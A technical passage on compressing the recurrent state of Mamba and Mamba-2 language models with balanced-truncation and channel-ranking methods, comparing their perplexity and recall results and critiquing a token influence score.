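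### Coefficients that depend on the input

Mamba is a state-space architecture used for language models. It recomputes $B$, $C$ and the step size, which controls forgetting, for each token. Such layers are called selective because they can store one token and ignore the next. If we freeze the coefficients at their values for a particular text, the layer is a linear time-varying system. A different text gives a different system, so the Gramians depend on the text.

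Chahine and colleagues tried the simplest remedy, averaging the coefficients over inputs and balancing the resulting fixed system. Averaging can fail badly. If $B_t$ is $+b$ on half of the tokens and $-b$ on the other half, its average is zero and the averaged system stores nothing, although the real one stores every token. In a test on film reviews, they reduced the state size from 128 to about 12 with competitive accuracy, but removing random directions did about as well, with more variation between runs. State size had little effect on accuracy in this model, so the test could hardly distinguish a good ranking from a poor one.

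Mamba-2, a later version, is easier to analyse. Each layer has many heads, and each head keeps a matrix $H_t$ with 128 columns:

$$H_t=a_tH_{t-1}+x_tB_t^\top,\qquad y_t=H_tC_t+D\,x_t.$$

Here $x_t$ is the content to store, $B_t$ is the write coupling, $C_t$ is the read coupling, and $a_t$ is a single number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the old state survives. Unrolling the recurrence gives, apart from the skip term $Dx_t$,

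$$y_t=\sum_{s\le t}(a_{s+1}\cdots a_t)\,(B_s^\top C_t)\,x_s.$$

The 128 dimensions therefore affect the output only through the inner products $B_s^\top C_t$ between earlier writes and the current read.

*GHOST* (Menezes and Kyrillidis, 2026) ranks the 128 columns, or channels, by scoring each one separately. A channel's score is its squared state times its squared read coupling at each token, averaged over tokens. This equals the average squared change in the layer's immediate output when that channel alone is set to zero. The paper compares this score with each factor alone on a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose original perplexity was 13.17.

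| Ranking | 50% of channels removed | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| State energy alone | 14.56 | 16.71 | 2,158 |
| Read coupling alone | 16.16 | 19.83 | 33.12 |
| Product | 14.23 | 16.16 | 25.07 |

This comparison at matched sizes favours combining the two factors. However, the score does not account for how channels add up or cancel, a weakness it shares with the coordinate-by-coordinate score for Farhat's circuit.

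### Balancing Mamba-2

Shang, Cao and Han (2026), in *Balanced State Subspaces with Spectral Rank Allocation for Mamba-2 State Compression*, include those cross-terms. They run the model on four sequences of 1,024 tokens and average the outer products of the couplings in each layer:

$$W_c=\frac1T\sum_t B_tB_t^\top,\qquad W_o=\frac1T\sum_t C_tC_t^\top.$$

These matrices replace the two Gramians, and the square roots of the eigenvalues of $W_cW_o$ replace the Hankel singular values. The usual decomposition then gives $r$ write directions, and orthonormalising them gives the columns of a matrix $Q$. The smaller layer uses $Q^\top B_t$ and $Q^\top C_t$ and leaves everything else unchanged. The recurrence can stay the same because $a_t$ is a single number, so multiplying by it commutes with any change of coordinates.

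A short calculation shows what the method optimises. If a write $B$ and a read $C$ are independent draws from the data, the mean squared value of $B^\top C$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(B^\top C)^2\right]=\mathrm{Tr}(W_cW_o)=\sum_i\sigma_i^2.$$

Discarding balanced directions with an oblique projection removes as little of this quantity as possible. Shang and colleagues use the orthogonal projection $QQ^\top$ instead, the same shortcut that Hamadouche and Hussain took, so their layers don't quite achieve this minimum. Using the read directions to transform $B_t$ and the write directions to transform $C_t$ would fix this with almost no extra computation.

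The time-varying recursions would keep more information. If each entry of $x_t$ is white noise with variance 1 and the couplings are fixed at their observed values, they become

$$P_t=a_t^2P_{t-1}+B_tB_t^\top,\qquad Q_t=C_tC_t^\top+a_{t+1}^2Q_{t+1},$$

where $P_t$ and $Q_t$ describe the state just after token $t$. With a constant $a$ and a long text, the averages of these matrices are $W_c$ and $W_o$ times the same constant, so the directions are the same. Real values of $a_t$ vary. A write that then decays by a factor of 0.99 per token contributes about 38 times as much to the sum of later squared states as an equal write that decays by 0.5, but $W_c$ counts them equally. Averaging also loses the information about which directions matter at the same time, and it ignores the size of $x_t$. Even the recursions would miss one effect, because changing a token also changes its $a_t$, $B_t$ and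 $C_t$.

The second part of the method decides how many directions each layer keeps. Starting from a small minimum, it repeatedly gives one more direction to the layer with the largest discarded $\sigma_i^2$ until it reaches the total number of directions allowed. This minimises the sum of discarded $\sigma_i^2$ across layers, but it assumes that equal values in different layers matter equally. Mamba-2 normalises each layer's output after the recurrence, so multiplying one layer's $C_t$ and $D$ by ten would barely change the model but would make that layer's $\sigma_i^2$ a hundred times larger.

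### Results against other rankings

The table gives the increase in perplexity on Wikipedia text for the smallest of the five models tested and for one ten times larger. The first four methods keep individual channels, and the others keep subspaces.

| What the method keeps | 130M, half | 130M, quarter | 1.3B, half | 1.3B, quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random channels | 56% | 235% | 48% | not run |
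| Channels with most state energy | 12% | 53% | 10% | 40% |
| Channels by energy times reads | 12% | 47% | 9% | 60% |
| GHOST | 12% | 53% | 9% | 84% |
| Random subspace | 79% | diverged | 31% | 206% |
| Top eigenvectors of $W_c$ | 7.4% | 28.6% | 6.1% | 27.7% |
| Top eigenvectors of $W_o$ | 10.0% | 34.7% | 4.9% | 23.3% |
| Balanced subspace | 7.2% | 25.4% | 5.0% | 22.7% |
| Balanced, ranks allocated by layer | 2.8% | 11.6% | 2.0% | 7.3% |

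The $W_c$ row is close to the equal-rank comparison with principal components that Hamadouche and Hussain's work lacked. It uses the writes rather than the accumulated state and doesn't subtract their mean, which suits an experiment that deletes components outright. Balancing beat the $W_c$ ranking in all eight comparisons across four models, but usually by a small margin. Most of the improvement over channel rankings came from using subspaces, and another large part came from distributing the ranks unevenly. The orthogonal projection may also have reduced balancing's measured advantage.

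The channel rankings support combining the two factors less than GHOST's own experiment did. With a quarter of the channels left, state energy alone did better than energy times reads in three of the five models, about equally well in one and slightly worse in the smallest. So multiplying excitation by visibility does not always rank channels better than excitation alone when the product leaves out the cross-terms.

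### Recall depends on the tail

Perplexity does not capture all of the damage. Shang and colleagues also placed a five-digit number in a 512-token text and tested whether the model could reproduce it. The table shows how much of the original model's accuracy remained, averaged over the five models.

| Method | Half the state | Quarter of the state |
|---|---|---|
| GHOST | 67% | 1% |
| Balanced, equal ranks | 69% | 5% |
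| Balanced, ranks allocated by layer | 97% | 77% |

In the smallest model, compressing a single layer to 8 directions reduced recall by 34 to 67 percentage points for three of the 24 layers and by at most 5 points for the other 21. The most sensitive layers tended to have unusually flat spectra, with many directions of similar value.

Balanced values can understate the importance of directions used for recall. Suppose an idealised memory layer stores 100 equally common keys, each written and read along its own direction. Each key's direction has a balanced value of 0.01, while a direction that every token writes and reads with unit strength has a value of 1. Deleting one key's direction barely changes the average output but makes that key impossible to recall. The balanced value is computed from separate averages over writes and reads, so it does not capture whether a read matches the particular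 earlier write that recall depends on.

Allocating ranks by discarded value protected the flat layers in this test but not on every task. The best allocation depends on which output the researcher wants to preserve. In the smallest model with half the state, allocating by discarded value reduced the perplexity increase from 7.2% to 2.8%, but accuracy at predicting a passage's last word fell from 37.1% to 32.0%. Shang and colleagues then compressed one layer at a time, found the six that mattered most for last-word accuracy, and guaranteed each at least an average share of the ranks. Last-word accuracy rose to 40.4%. But when the same model kept only a quarter of the state, this version's recall of the five-digit number fell to zero, compared with 43% for allocation by discarded value.

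### Why good compression does not confirm the directions

When Shang and colleagues recomputed the directions from other texts, individual directions rotated by up to 90 degrees. The 64-dimensional subspaces still overlapped by 76% to 91%, compared with 50% for random subspaces of that size, and performance stayed similar. Many values below the first are nearly equal, so a few thousand tokens are not enough to determine which direction ranks tenth and which twentieth. The compression results therefore support the importance of the subspace as a whole, but they give no reason to attach a meaning to direction 10 or to believe that it matters more than direction 20. Shang and colleagues did not test this by removing balanced directions one at a time.

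The best subspace depends on the text. When the directions were computed from the test text itself, the degradation from halving the state of the larger model in the table above fell from about 5% to 1%. This method is useless for compression because it requires the test text in advance, but the difference shows how much accuracy a fixed subspace loses on new text.

*An Exact Instrument for State Usage in Selective State-Space Models* (2026) measures this loss for individual state variables, or modes. The state matrix is diagonal, so a layer's output is a sum of one contribution per mode. The squared error from removing any set of modes is then the sum of all inner products between the removed contributions, including the cross-terms that single-channel scores omit.

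In Mamba models with up to 7 billion parameters, the modes in use changed with the input, mainly because $B_t$ changed. Choosing modes separately for each stretch of text beat every fixed ranking tested, including one by Hankel singular values, and matched the original perplexity with half the state. This gain is an upper limit because the choice used the text being scored, and choosing from earlier text alone recovered only part of it.

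### A score for tokens

The same coefficients can rank tokens instead of directions. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-Based Language Model* (Mabrok and Zafari, 2025) defines a token's influence score in Mamba as the sum of the sizes of its effects on the layer's output at the token's position and all later ones. The paper computes the score in each layer with a backward recursion through the text, similar to the one for the observability Gramian, and then averages over layers.

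The algorithm takes absolute values before adding up the state entries. In Farhat's circuit, where two equal effects cancel, it would therefore give a positive score to an input that has no effect through the state. As printed, it also uses the write coupling before it is multiplied by the step size. Mamba ignores a token by giving it a step size near zero, so a token that Mamba ignores can still get a high score.

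Mabrok and Zafari computed the scores in six experiments on one model with 130 million parameters and two with 2.8 billion, one of them trained on the filtered SlimPajama dataset.

| What they varied | Main result |
|---|---|
| Sampling temperature | No consistent trend |
| Type of prompt | Highest type 11% above the lowest in the SlimPajama model |
| Content or function words | Content words 15–20% higher in the SlimPajama model |
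| Layer | Last third of layers 6 to 11 times higher than the first third |
| Position of key information | 282 at the end of the prompt and 254 at the start, in the SlimPajama model |
| Typos and other changes | Typos raised scores by 6% in the small model, while changes lowered them by 2–7% in the SlimPajama model |

The paper interprets the higher score for key information at the end as a bias toward recent tokens and recommends putting important instructions last. But prompt tokens also scored higher than the generated tokens after them, partly because the score favors earlier tokens, which have more later outputs to affect. The proposed law that influence grows with the logarithm of model size is based on only two sizes. Comparisons between layers are also doubtful, since a layer's weights can be rescaled without changing the model's output.

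None of the six experiments tests whether the ranking is causal. The typo experiment changes the input but measures the change in the score, not in the model's predictions. A direct test would replace high-scoring and low-scoring tokens in turn and compare how much the predictions change.
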